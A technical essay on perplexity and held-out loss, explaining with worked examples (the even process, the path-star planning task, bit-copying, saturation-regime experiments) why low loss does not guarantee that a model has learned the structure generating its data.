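# Perplexity and understanding: judging whether a predictive model has learned the structure behind its data

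## What perplexity measures and why it was taken as a sign of understanding

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity is the standard score for those probabilities, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next in text outside its training data. For decades engineers used perplexity to measure predictive accuracy. More recently, researchers have also taken low perplexity as a sign that a model has learned the structure behind the text, such as a grammar, a body of facts or a physical process.

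### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

Write q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) for the probability that a model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these terms is the model's probability for the whole document. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, note that next-token prediction is therefore the same statistical task as learning the distribution of whole documents, if one ignores the cost of computation. Training lowers the average loss

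L(q) = −(1/n) · E[ log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ],

where E is the average over documents of n tokens from the true source p. This is the cross-entropy of the model on the source, per token. Nobody can average over every possible document, so researchers take a long stretch of text that they kept out of training and compute the average there. The result is the held-out loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

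perplexity = exp(L).

If the loss L is computed with base-2 logarithms, it is in bits and the perplexity is 2 to the power L. The perplexity is the same for any other base, provided that base is also the one raised to the power L.

If a source emits one of four tokens at random, each with probability 1/4, and a model gives each of them 1/4, the loss on every token is −ln(1/4), about 1.386 (or 2 bits). The perplexity is exactly 4, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A model that puts 0.7 on the first token and 0.1 on each of the others does worse on the same source because its confidence is misplaced. Its average loss is about 1.816 and its perplexity is about 6.1, which is more than the number of possible tokens.

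Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, interpret perplexity as an average branching factor, the effective number of words that could come next at a typical position. A perplexity of 1 would require the model to assign probability 1 to every correct token. New text always contains some uncertainty, so they advise checking whether test text has leaked into the training data if perplexity is very close to 1. Two models' perplexities are comparable only when the models share a vocabulary and are tested on the same text, since splitting text into tokens differently changes the units being averaged over.

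Perplexity was first used in speech recognition, to describe tasks rather than models. In 1977, Jelinek and colleagues at IBM wanted to measure how hard a recognition task is. They showed by counterexample that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words a grammar allows next is an adequate measure. One task in their comparison had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a word perplexity of only 6.41, while another had 250 words and a perplexity of 7.74, so the task with the larger vocabulary left less real choice at a typical point. According to *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, this group was also the first to use the terms "perplexity" and "language model" for the technology.

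### The floor under the loss

No predictor can remove the uncertainty inherent in a source. Entropy measures this uncertainty as the average of −log p(x) under the true probabilities. The entropy rate is the limit of a sequence's entropy divided by its length, as the length grows. This limit always exists for a stationary source, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time.

The entropy enters the loss through one line of algebra. For any document x,

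−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

Average both sides over documents from p, and divide by n:

L(q) = H(p)/n + KL(p‖q)/n.

H(p)/n is the source's entropy per token, which tends to the entropy rate as documents get longer. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the true probability of a document and the model's. It is never negative because the logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only when q equals p on every document the source can produce. H(p)/n is therefore the lowest average loss per token any model can achieve, and the divergence term is the most that a better model could reduce the loss. In the example above, the overconfident model's loss of 1.816 is the sum of 1.386 from entropy and 0.430 from divergence. The corresponding factors multiply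 in perplexity, so the model's perplexity of 6.1 is 4 times 1.54.

Changing the model changes only the divergence, so if two models have different losses on the same source, they differ only in divergence. A single loss does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. A loss of 1.8 could come from a perfect model of a noisy source or a poor model of a more predictable one, and nobody knows the entropy of natural text. A model's cross-entropy gives an upper bound on that entropy. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and measured its cross-entropy on a sample of printed English. It concluded that English carries at most 1.75 bits per character. This figure is approximate because the statistics of a natural language are not stationary.

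The chain rule also splits the divergence into next-token errors, each weighted by how often the source produces its context. Errors in contexts the source rarely produces therefore get little weight, and errors in contexts it never produces get none.

### What produces the data

Whether a model has learned the structure behind its data is a well-defined question only if a definite structure produced the data. The simplest such structure is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a table listing the legal symbols in each state and the state each symbol leads to. If each state also assigns probabilities to its legal symbols, the automaton can generate random text.

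A hidden Markov model also moves among states, but an observer sees only the tokens it emits, and the same token may lead from one state to several others. The model is defined by the probabilities Pr(x, s′ | s) of emitting token x and moving to state s′ from state s. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example called Zero-One-Random, which cycles through three states. The first emits 0, the second emits 1, and the third emits the result of a fair coin flip. An observer who knows the position in the cycle is uncertain about only one token in three, so the entropy rate is 1/3 of a bit per token and the lowest possible perplexity is about 1.26. A model that has learned only that 0 and 1 are equally common has a perplexity of 2.

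A probabilistic grammar generates text by beginning with a start symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols with strings, choosing among its rules at random with fixed probabilities. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Two rules can generate every balanced string of brackets: replace S with "( S ) S", or replace S with nothing. To know whether a closing bracket is legal, a reader has to keep count of the open ones. That count has no upper limit, so a finite automaton cannot track it.

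Physics and statistics supply two more structures. An equation of motion specifies how a physical state changes. Newton's laws, for example, determine the planets' positions and velocities at the next moment from their current ones. A causal graph has variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects, with a rule that sets each variable from its direct causes and some noise. The graph and its rules determine both the distribution of the data and what would happen under an intervention, when someone sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes.

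When researchers say that a predictive model has a "world model", they mean that it has learned a state space and rules that govern it.

### Why low loss looked like understanding

According to Serrano and colleagues, language researchers thought for many years that a good language model was useful only for judging fluency. They show why that view changed with a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Grammar is enough to predict that a number will follow "in the year", but it allows 1501 as readily as 1776, so past a certain point a model needs some knowledge of history to lower its loss further. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger claim, that good next-token prediction means that "you understand the underlying reality" behind the token. Shai and colleagues, who quote the remark, call this kind of intuition natural but not formal.

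A formal version had existed since the 1990s in computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, begin by sorting pasts. Two pasts belong together if they give the same probabilities to every possible future, of every length. The resulting classes are the causal states of the process. In Zero-One-Random, once the observed past is long enough to reveal the position in the cycle, there are three of them, one for each position. How the earlier coin flips landed makes no difference. (The word "causal" promises little. Shalizi and Crutchfield mean by it only that one class of events regularly succeeds another, and nothing in the definition covers interventions.)

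Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that if another way of sorting pasts into states predicts futures of every length as well as the causal states do, it must be a refinement of them. This means that each of its states lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with a total probability of zero. The proof uses the fact that if one state held pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be a weighted average of two different distributions, and the entropy of such an average is strictly greater than the average of the two entropies. For instance, merging the position before the 0 with the position before the coin flip gives a forecast of "0 with probability 3/4". The entropy of that forecast is 0.81 bits, compared with an average of 0.5 bits when the positions are kept apart.

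This is the best argument for treating loss as a proxy for understanding. A predictor that discards a distinction that affects the future has a higher loss, so an exact predictor has discarded none. It may still keep distinctions that don't matter. For example, a predictor of Zero-One-Random that also stored the last coin flip would hold redundant copies of its states and predict just as well. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that the causal states need the least memory of any equally predictive set, and that any such set needing the same amount of memory is the same set under other labels, again ignoring pasts of probability zero. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) restate this result in *Taxonomy of Prediction* by saying that the minimal optimal predictor of a process is unique.

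The theorem concerns futures of every length, but a language model is trained to predict one token at a time, and two states can give the same probabilities for the next token. An observer who joins Zero-One-Random midway and sees 01 can work out that the coin flip comes next. One who sees 10 cannot tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds on the next token, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. By the chain rule, next-token predictions that are exact after every context multiply into exact probabilities for every longer future. A model at the floor therefore distinguishes the two pasts in its predictions of longer futures, even though its next-token prediction is the same for both.

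It is less clear where the separation sits inside the model. A recurrent network never rereads its input, so the fixed number of values it carries forward must hold the separation. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, can look back at its whole context at every step, so the theorem constrains its predictions but doesn't imply that one place in the network holds the state. Shai and colleagues found such states in small transformers, as did Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) in *Beliefs in feedback*, but these are experimental findings, not consequences of the theorem.

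The predictor's state differs from the generator's. Someone who knows every rule of a hidden Markov model still has to infer which hidden state it is in. The predictor's state is therefore a probability distribution over the hidden states, often called a belief state, which is updated by Bayes' rule with each token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that supports the same forecasts of the future as the entire past. In one of Shai and colleagues' examples, the generator has only three hidden states, but the predictor's belief states form an intricate fractal.

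### Models that are only nearly exact

The argument is about exact prediction, and real models are only nearly exact. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume a stationary source and exact knowledge of the probabilities of sequences of every length, whereas a trained model has a finite size and learns from a finite sample. Exact prediction can also be computationally infeasible even when the process that generates the data is simple. Cao and Vempala give the example of a line that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily write such lines by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the line from left to right must factor the number, which most computer scientists assume is infeasible for large numbers.

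Cao and Vempala also bound how much a model's behaviour can differ from the source when its perplexity is close to the minimum. For any yes-or-no test that examines a context and the k tokens after it, the model's continuations and the real ones have pass rates that differ by at most √(kδ/2), averaged over contexts from the source, where δ is the divergence per token. A δ of 0.001 raises the perplexity by a tenth of a percent, which most people would ignore, but when k is 20 the bound allows the pass rates to differ by up to ten percentage points.

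Their main theorem is more favourable to the proxy. If some test separates the model's text from real text with advantage α, then reweighting the model's predictions with that test lowers the loss by at least α²/4k. So if no slightly larger network can lower a model's loss by that much, no test of bounded size can separate its text from real text with that advantage. The theorem covers recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the minimum loss, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It applies only to output on contexts that the source produces and leaves open what the model does on others. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes the related point that analysing the ideal predictor does not predict how a trained model will generalize to sequences held out of its training. Perplexity also cannot rank models that have reached the minimum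 held-out loss, a condition known as the saturation regime.

### Understanding as recovery

"Understanding" needs a narrow definition before experiments can test it. Here it means recovery, which is agreement between a model and the generating structure under a test that specifies the structure, the inputs, and what counts as agreement. For Zero-One-Random, one test could compare the model's two-token forecasts after 01 and after 10 with the true ones. Another could train a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, to identify the position in the cycle. A model might pass one test and fail the other, so a claim that it "understands" the process can't be checked unless the test is specified. Recovery does not imply that a model is conscious or that its tokens mean anything to it.

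## Working out how much loss the missing structure can cost

Held-out loss can reveal that a model has missed some structure only if missing it raises the loss noticeably. For a known source, this increase can be calculated before testing a model by subtracting the floor from the loss of the best predictor that lacks the structure. If a model's loss exceeds the floor by less than this increase, the model must have captured at least part of the structure, because no predictor without it could score so well. If the loss exceeds the floor by more, the model may lack the structure, or it may have it and make its errors elsewhere.

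### Computing the floor

The floor is easiest to compute when the current state and the emitted symbol together fix the next state, as they do in Zero-One-Random. A predictor that has located the state then never loses track of it, and the floor is the uncertainty in each state weighted by how often the source is there:

h = −Σₛ π(s) Σₓ Pr(x | s) log₂ Pr(x | s),

where π(s) is the long-run fraction of time in state s. *Algebraic Theory of Patterns as Generalized Symmetries* (2022) gives an equivalent formula in terms of the transition matrices between causal states.

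The formula fails for hidden Markov models in which one symbol can lead to several states. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, describe a source with three hidden states and two equally likely moves from each. Two of the states always emit 0, and the third emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. The source spends half its time in the third state, so the formula gives 0.5 bits per symbol, which would be correct for a predictor that was always given the state. The true entropy rate is higher, about 0.678 bits, because someone who sees only the symbols cannot tell after a 0 which state the source is in.

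The forward algorithm handles these cases. For each state s it keeps αₜ(s), the probability that the source has emitted the first t tokens and is now in s. When the next token arrives, the update is

αₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ αₜ(s) · Pr(xₜ₊₁, s′ | s).

The sum of α over all states is the probability of the text so far. Dividing each sum by the one before it gives the exact probability of the latest token, and the average of −log of these ratios approaches the floor over a long sample. (Dividing α by its own sum gives the belief state described above.)

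For a probabilistic context-free grammar, the corresponding method is the inside algorithm. It computes the probability that each grammar symbol expands into exactly the words in each stretch of a sentence. It starts with single words and works up to longer stretches, summing over the rules that could apply and the places where the stretch could split. The probability that the start symbol expands into the whole sentence is the sentence's probability, which is enough to calculate an average loss. Token-by-token predictions also require the total probability of all sentences that begin with a given prefix, which a modified parser can compute.

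Jumelet and Zuidema did this in *Transparency at the Source* (2023) for a grammar large enough to resemble English. They induced 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, generated 7.5 million sentences from the rules, and trained small transformers on them. The lowest possible perplexity for left-to-right prediction was 183.1. A model with the GPT-2 design reached 192.8 and one with the OPT design reached 194.2. For models that fill in a hidden word using the context on both sides, the lowest possible perplexity was 63.9 and the best model reached 71.1. The ratio of a model's perplexity to the lowest possible one is the exponential of its divergence from the source, so the GPT-2 model's ratio of 1.053 corresponds to 0.052 nats (0.074 bits) per token. This figure is rough because the parser was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema computed the left-to-right probabilities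 for only 1,100 tokens.

The same GPT-2 design, trained on the original book sentences, had a perplexity of 115.0 on that kind of text. That is far below 183.1, the floor set by a perfect model of the artificial text, so comparing the raw perplexities without knowing the floor would have been badly misleading. Even with the floor, the gap has limited use, because the model that scored 192.8 could entirely lack any structure whose absence adds less than 0.074 bits per token to the loss.

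### The even process

Missing a structure can add far less loss than that. Crutchfield and Feldman analyse a two-state source called the even process. State A emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. State B always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s come in pairs, so any run of 1s between two 0s has even length.

The source reaches B only from A, and it moves there half the time, so it visits B half as often as A. It therefore spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. A symbol emitted from A carries 1 bit of uncertainty and a symbol emitted from B carries none, so the lowest possible loss is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. This corresponds to a perplexity of 2^(2/3), or about 1.5874.

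To predict this process well, a model only has to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. A fixed window of recent symbols won't always show which, because a run of 1s can be longer than the window. In the terms of *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), the process has infinite Markov order but finitely many states.

The best predictor that sees only the last 20 symbols can still give the exact probabilities for the next symbol if the window contains a 0, because it can count the 1s after it. The state is ambiguous only when all 20 symbols are 1s. Starting from A, this happens when state A emits 1 ten times in a row, which has probability 1/1024. Starting from B, the first 1 is certain and A must then emit 1 ten times, so the probability is again 1/1024. Because twenty 1s are equally likely from either state, they give no evidence about which one the source is in.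 The predictor therefore uses the long-run odds of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and gives the next symbol a 1/3 chance of being 0.

The entropy of that forecast is 0.918 bits. A predictor that knew the state would average 0.667 bits in the same contexts. The cost of the missing memory is

(0.918 − 0.667) / 1024 ≈ 0.00025 bits per symbol,

which raises the perplexity from 1.5874 to 1.5877. Yet the predictor cannot tell whether a 0 is possible. After a 0 and twenty 1s, the next symbol is a 0 half the time. After a 0 and twenty-one 1s, a 0 is impossible. The predictor gives it probability 1/3 in both cases, and if it generates text for long enough, it will break the one rule that defines the process.

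A longer window makes the loss even less informative. The extra loss from the missing structure halves with every two symbols added to the window, which agrees with the exponential decay that Crutchfield and Feldman fitted numerically. With a window of 40 symbols, it is about a quarter of a millionth of a bit, even though the predictor still cannot keep count through a long run.

The extra loss from missing the structure depends on what the structure is, not on the lowest achievable loss. Crutchfield and Feldman describe two other processes with an entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit per symbol. The golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row and otherwise flips a fair coin. The random-random-XOR process emits two coin flips and then a third symbol that is 1 if the flips differed and 0 if they matched, so a predictor has to work out where each group of three begins.

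| Process | Floor (bits) | Cost of having no memory (bits) | Cost of a 20-symbol window (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.00025 |
| Random-random-XOR | 0.667 | 0.333 | about 0.007 |

The last entry is an extrapolation from Crutchfield and Feldman's fitted curve. Measuring loss would reveal that a model is limited to a 20-symbol window much sooner on the random-random-XOR process than on the even process, although predicting either process exactly requires unlimited context.

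*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general limit on this extra loss. Let I be the mutual information between past and future, the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. The best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols then has an average extra loss of at most I/ℓ per symbol, compared with the best predictor that sees the whole past. This is because the extra losses for windows of length 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to I, and no window has a greater extra loss than a shorter one. So ℓ times the extra loss for a window of length ℓ cannot exceed I.

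For a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most log n. The even process has two states, so the bound for a 20-symbol window is 0.05 bits, about 200 times the actual extra loss. The bound does not depend on how far back the dependencies reach. Sharan and colleagues consider this good news for tasks such as financial forecasting, where the goal is low average error. For tasks where long-range structure matters, such as modeling a narrative, they see it as a reason to distrust average error and suggest scoring models only at chosen time steps or giving more weight to rarer observations.

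### The path-star task

The contexts that show what the predictor has failed to learn are rare in the even process, but every sequence in the path-star task has one, always in the same place. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task as a minimal problem that requires planning. Its graph has several arms of equal length extending from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the centre and the goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Since the prompt determines the answer, the lowest possible loss on the answer's tokens is zero, which is a perplexity of 1.

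Suppose there are five arms and ten nodes to predict. A model that can follow an arm, but cannot identify which arm leads to the goal, gives the correct first node probability 1/5 and each later correct node probability 1. When the evaluator supplies the true prefix at every step, as the standard loss calculation does, the model's expected accuracy per token is (0.2 + 9)/10, or 92%. When the model generates the path unaided, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it gets 20% of whole paths right.

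The guessing model's loss is ln 5 divided by 10, or 0.161 nats per token, and its perplexity is 1.17. A model that gave every correct node a probability of 0.85 would have the same perplexity, but it would get every path right if it always output its most probable token. The same average loss is therefore consistent with 20% success and with 100%, depending on how the loss is spread over the ten tokens. The loss at the first position distinguishes the two models, since it is 1.61 nats for the guessing model and 0.16 for the other. The average becomes less informative as the arms get longer. With 100 nodes to predict, the guessing model's per-token accuracy would be 99.2%, but it would still get only one path in five right.

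Next-token training tends to produce this guessing model because teacher forcing gives the model the correct answer up to the current position. From the second node on, the model can find the next node by looking up the only edge that leads outward from the node it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first node provides a training signal for planning. Predicting that node means tracing the arm back from the goal one edge at a time, and a single wrong link makes the result arbitrary. Getting most of the steps right therefore doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent has little signal to learn from.

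Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs each. On new graphs with five arms, the models got between 19.1% and 20.2% of whole paths right, about the 20% expected by chance. To check for the shortcut, they gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first node. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

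The models could represent a solution. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards from the goal, all three got at least 99% right. GPT-2 Large also reached 99.0% in the original direction when trained with dummy tokens in place of the revealed answer, but the two models trained from scratch got none right with this method. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes this remedy as inconsistent.

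Newer results narrow the claim that next-token training fails completely here. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to predict only the first node and counted how many steps of lookahead they could discover. A small transformer managed three, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, given a few examples in its prompt and with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. The small transformers first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is the guessing model's level, and then either found the full strategy or memorized the training graphs. When trained instead to write out the backward search before answering, models solved graphs that needed twenty steps.

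The way the model receives the graph also matters. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had a transformer memorize the edges of one very large path-star graph during training instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. It then found paths to goals that it had never seen at the end of a full path. Changing the training objective can help too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict several future tokens at once, and it traces their success to the fact that the graph is easier to solve from the end node. These results change which models fail, but the arithmetic of the average is the same for any model that does. (Cumulative Connect-4, played on a board so tall that columns are rarely full, dilutes errors in a similar way.)

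### A proof that confident models have hidden errors

The even process and the path-star task are special cases, chosen because failures on them are hard to detect. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of transformers must fail on some inputs in a way that barely affects perplexity. In their task, the model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol, and must then copy the string.

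The proof uses a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For a given transformer and any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that two prompts with the same length and last token produce output probabilities within ε of each other if they differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions. Because δ doesn't depend on the prompt's length, changing a single token other than the last has almost no effect on the output when the prompt is long enough.

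Suppose a model confidently copies strings of 0s of every length. If the last bit of a very long string of N bits is changed to 1, the new prompt is so similar to the original that the model still outputs all 0s, and the copy is wrong. The wrong bit has a large loss, but the other N − 1 bits have almost none. If the model copies the original strings with complete certainty, the log-perplexity, which is the average loss per bit, tends to zero as N grows, even though the model copies none of these altered strings correctly.

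The theorem assumes that the model uses compact position encodings, meaning that the numbers marking each position stay within a bounded region however long the text is. According to Veličković and colleagues, most common encodings, including rotary ones, meet this condition. The model must also copy every prefix of some infinite string with a probability per bit that stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin, and it must always output its most probable bit. With random sampling, a similar result holds as long as random errors over the whole string remain unlikely. Finally, the implementation must keep probabilities from falling to zero. Otherwise, one wrong bit could add so much loss that the average would stay high even over a very long string.

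Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B, which they prompted to copy strings of up to about 1,000 bits. They compared strings of 0s with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results show the same trend, but they are noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. Pasten and colleagues saw related behaviour in other models. With a prompt of 190 zeros, changing one randomly chosen digit never altered any model's next token, and changing nine altered it in only two models.

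This is strong evidence that low perplexity on a long input does not guarantee a correct output, but weaker evidence about a whole test set. The theorem proves that bad strings exist but doesn't establish how common they are, and long runs of 0s that end in a 1 are extremely rare among random strings.

### When confidence distorts the score

Averaging explains all the failures so far. In each case the loss was high at the position where the model went wrong, and the other positions drowned it out. Veličković and colleagues argue that perplexity has another fault, which appears even when there is only one token to predict. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

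L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

A model with 90% accuracy and 99.9% confidence in every prediction has a log-perplexity of 0.692 nats. A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.500 nats, so it scores better despite being less accurate. The more accurate model scores barely better than a coin flip (0.693 nats) because each of its mistakes has a loss of 6.9 nats.

An equal-perplexity curve shows how accurate a model must be at each level of confidence to match a given rival's log-perplexity. We get the curve by setting the two models' log-perplexities equal and solving for accuracy. At 99.9% confidence, a model needs about 92.8% accuracy to match the 80% model's log-perplexity of 0.500. As confidence approaches 100%, so does the required accuracy. Higher confidence can also lower the required accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a log-perplexity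 of 0.551, which a rival with 80% confidence can match with 76.3% accuracy.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. People who act on the stated probabilities have good reason to avoid a model that is wrong one time in ten when its probabilities imply one time in a thousand. But someone comparing how much the models have learned about the task wants to set this overconfidence aside, and recalibration does so in this simple setting. Lowering the 90% model's confidence to 90% leaves its answers unchanged and reduces its log-perplexity to 0.325, well below the other model's 0.500.

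Recalibration would not improve the predictor of the even process, because its probabilities are already the best possible given the symbols available to it. Its loss after long runs of 1s reveals the missing structure. Long-context versions of perplexity that score only selected tokens can reduce dilution, but they still penalize confident mistakes in the same way.

Veličković and colleagues tested how often confidence misleads in practice by training a transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and scored each saved version. On held-out strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity ranked the versions well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was +0.31, so perplexity was a poor guide to accuracy.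 The most accurate version on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident. The experiment used one small model and a task that transformers are known to do poorly on at new lengths, so the figures may not carry over to other settings.

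## What the loss cannot decide when models tie

The models that failed on the even process, the path-star task and the copying task all had extra loss because of what they had not learned. The extra loss was sometimes tiny, but a precise enough measurement would have found it. Other differences between models add no loss, so measuring loss on even an unlimited test set would not reveal them.

### The saturation regime

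A large network usually has enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly, and it can do so in many ways. Theorists call this the interpolation regime. Models in this regime can differ in how well they predict new data from the same source, which held-out loss measures. In the saturation regime, the models have also reached the minimum held-out loss, so they no longer differ in this respect. They can still differ in how they represent text internally, how they respond to prompts the source never produces, and how they change under further training.

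Liu, Xie and colleagues introduced the term in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). Reaching the floor on natural text would have taken too much compute, so they generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute: a random probabilistic context-free grammar with 50 grammar symbols, a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states, and a small version of Meta's language model OPT, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They trained masked language models, which fill in one hidden token using the context on both sides. The floor for such a model is the average entropy of the hidden token given all the others. It was 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for the OPT text.

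To test for structure in the grammar models, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations. The classifier had to name the grammar symbol most likely to have produced a stretch of the sentence, 32 words long in task A and 16 in task B. The words determine the right answer, so a model of the source has everything it needs to work it out. They compared three models:

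| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained adversarially | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model had the same architecture as the normal one but an extra training objective. At each stage, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the task on some sentences, then adjusted the network to make that classifier as wrong as possible on other sentences while still minimizing the ordinary loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation of each position is the list of correct probabilities for the token there. A large enough transformer could implement it, but they only needed to compute the probabilities and train the classifier on them.

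The lookup table had the best loss but did worst on both tasks. The two trained networks are still 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the floor, so small differences in their predictions could explain part of the gap between their scores. Prediction errors can't explain the lookup table's score, because its predictions are perfect. But that score depends on using a linear classifier. A more powerful classifier might extract the symbol from the same probabilities, so the result shows that the symbol is hard to extract but doesn't settle whether the information is missing.

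Liu and colleagues also made two comparisons without sabotaging any model. When they kept training a model after its loss had levelled off, its accuracy on the classification tasks kept rising. Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones did better, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text.

### Why training continues to change a model at the floor

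It may seem odd that a model can improve after its loss has stopped falling. The reason lies in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Suppose a model gives a fair coin flip its correct probability of 1/2. An example of heads still pushes the model's probability for heads up, and an example of tails pushes it down. These pushes cancel on average but not in any one batch, so the weights keep jittering. (In a task where the loss can reach zero on every example, the gradients all vanish there and the jitter stops.)

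Liu and colleagues prove that the jitter has a direction. They assume that the weights with minimum loss form a smooth connected surface, and they start the model on it. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the weights θ drift along the surface according to

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr[∇²L(θ)],

where t is the number of steps times η², and ∇_Γ is the gradient along the surface. The matrix ∇²L is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight separately. With batches of B examples the drift is B times slower. The proof rests on an identity that holds only at the minimum, where the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. The noise is therefore largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

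A minimum with a small trace is called flat. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace on average, so small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss at a flat minimum. In the experiments, flatter models also had more accessible structure. On a third grammar task, about stretches of eight words, the normal and adversarial models had the same loss of 3.20, but the normal model scored 55.7% with a trace of 8.01 and the adversarial one scored 50.2% with a trace of 19.34. When Liu and colleagues trained past convergence with plain stochastic gradient descent, the trace fell, as the theorem predicts, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model. These correlations don't establish that flatness causes the better scores.

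A proof connects the two in one small case. The sentences are strings of brackets of a fixed even length, half of them left brackets, and a one-layer transformer has to name a masked bracket. It can do this by counting. If the visible brackets include one more right bracket than left, the masked one must be a left bracket, and two neurons are enough to compute the difference. The network can also in effect memorize the answers, by using many neurons with random weights and setting their output coefficients so that the answer is right for every sentence.

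Both solutions have zero loss. The new task is to compute the difference between the number of left and right brackets in arbitrary strings, most of which don't balance. The counting solution already has the features this requires. It is also flatter, because only one of its two neurons is active on any input. The memorizing solution has many active neurons whose outputs partly cancel, and a small change in the weights upsets the cancellation. Liu and colleagues prove that refitting only the output layer of the flattest solution on n examples of the new task gives zero error on that task with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

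The theorem assumes the flattest solution and does not show that training would reach it. The drift described above could not take training there, because that drift depends on jitter in the gradients. The visible brackets fully determine the masked one, so the loss can reach zero, where no example has any gradient and there is no jitter.

### What the data leave undetermined

Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when the data distribution does not determine it, however much data there is. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that much of what people value in language models is non-identifiable. They distinguish three kinds of non-identifiability, which concern how a model responds to impossible prompts, how it responds to very rare prompts, and which weights it uses to produce its responses.

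Reizinger and colleagues give an example of impossible prompts using the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it: a string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so the source never produces it, and a model can complete it in any way without changing its loss. If the model completes it as abaabb, the string still satisfies the first rule. They call this behavior "rule extrapolation".

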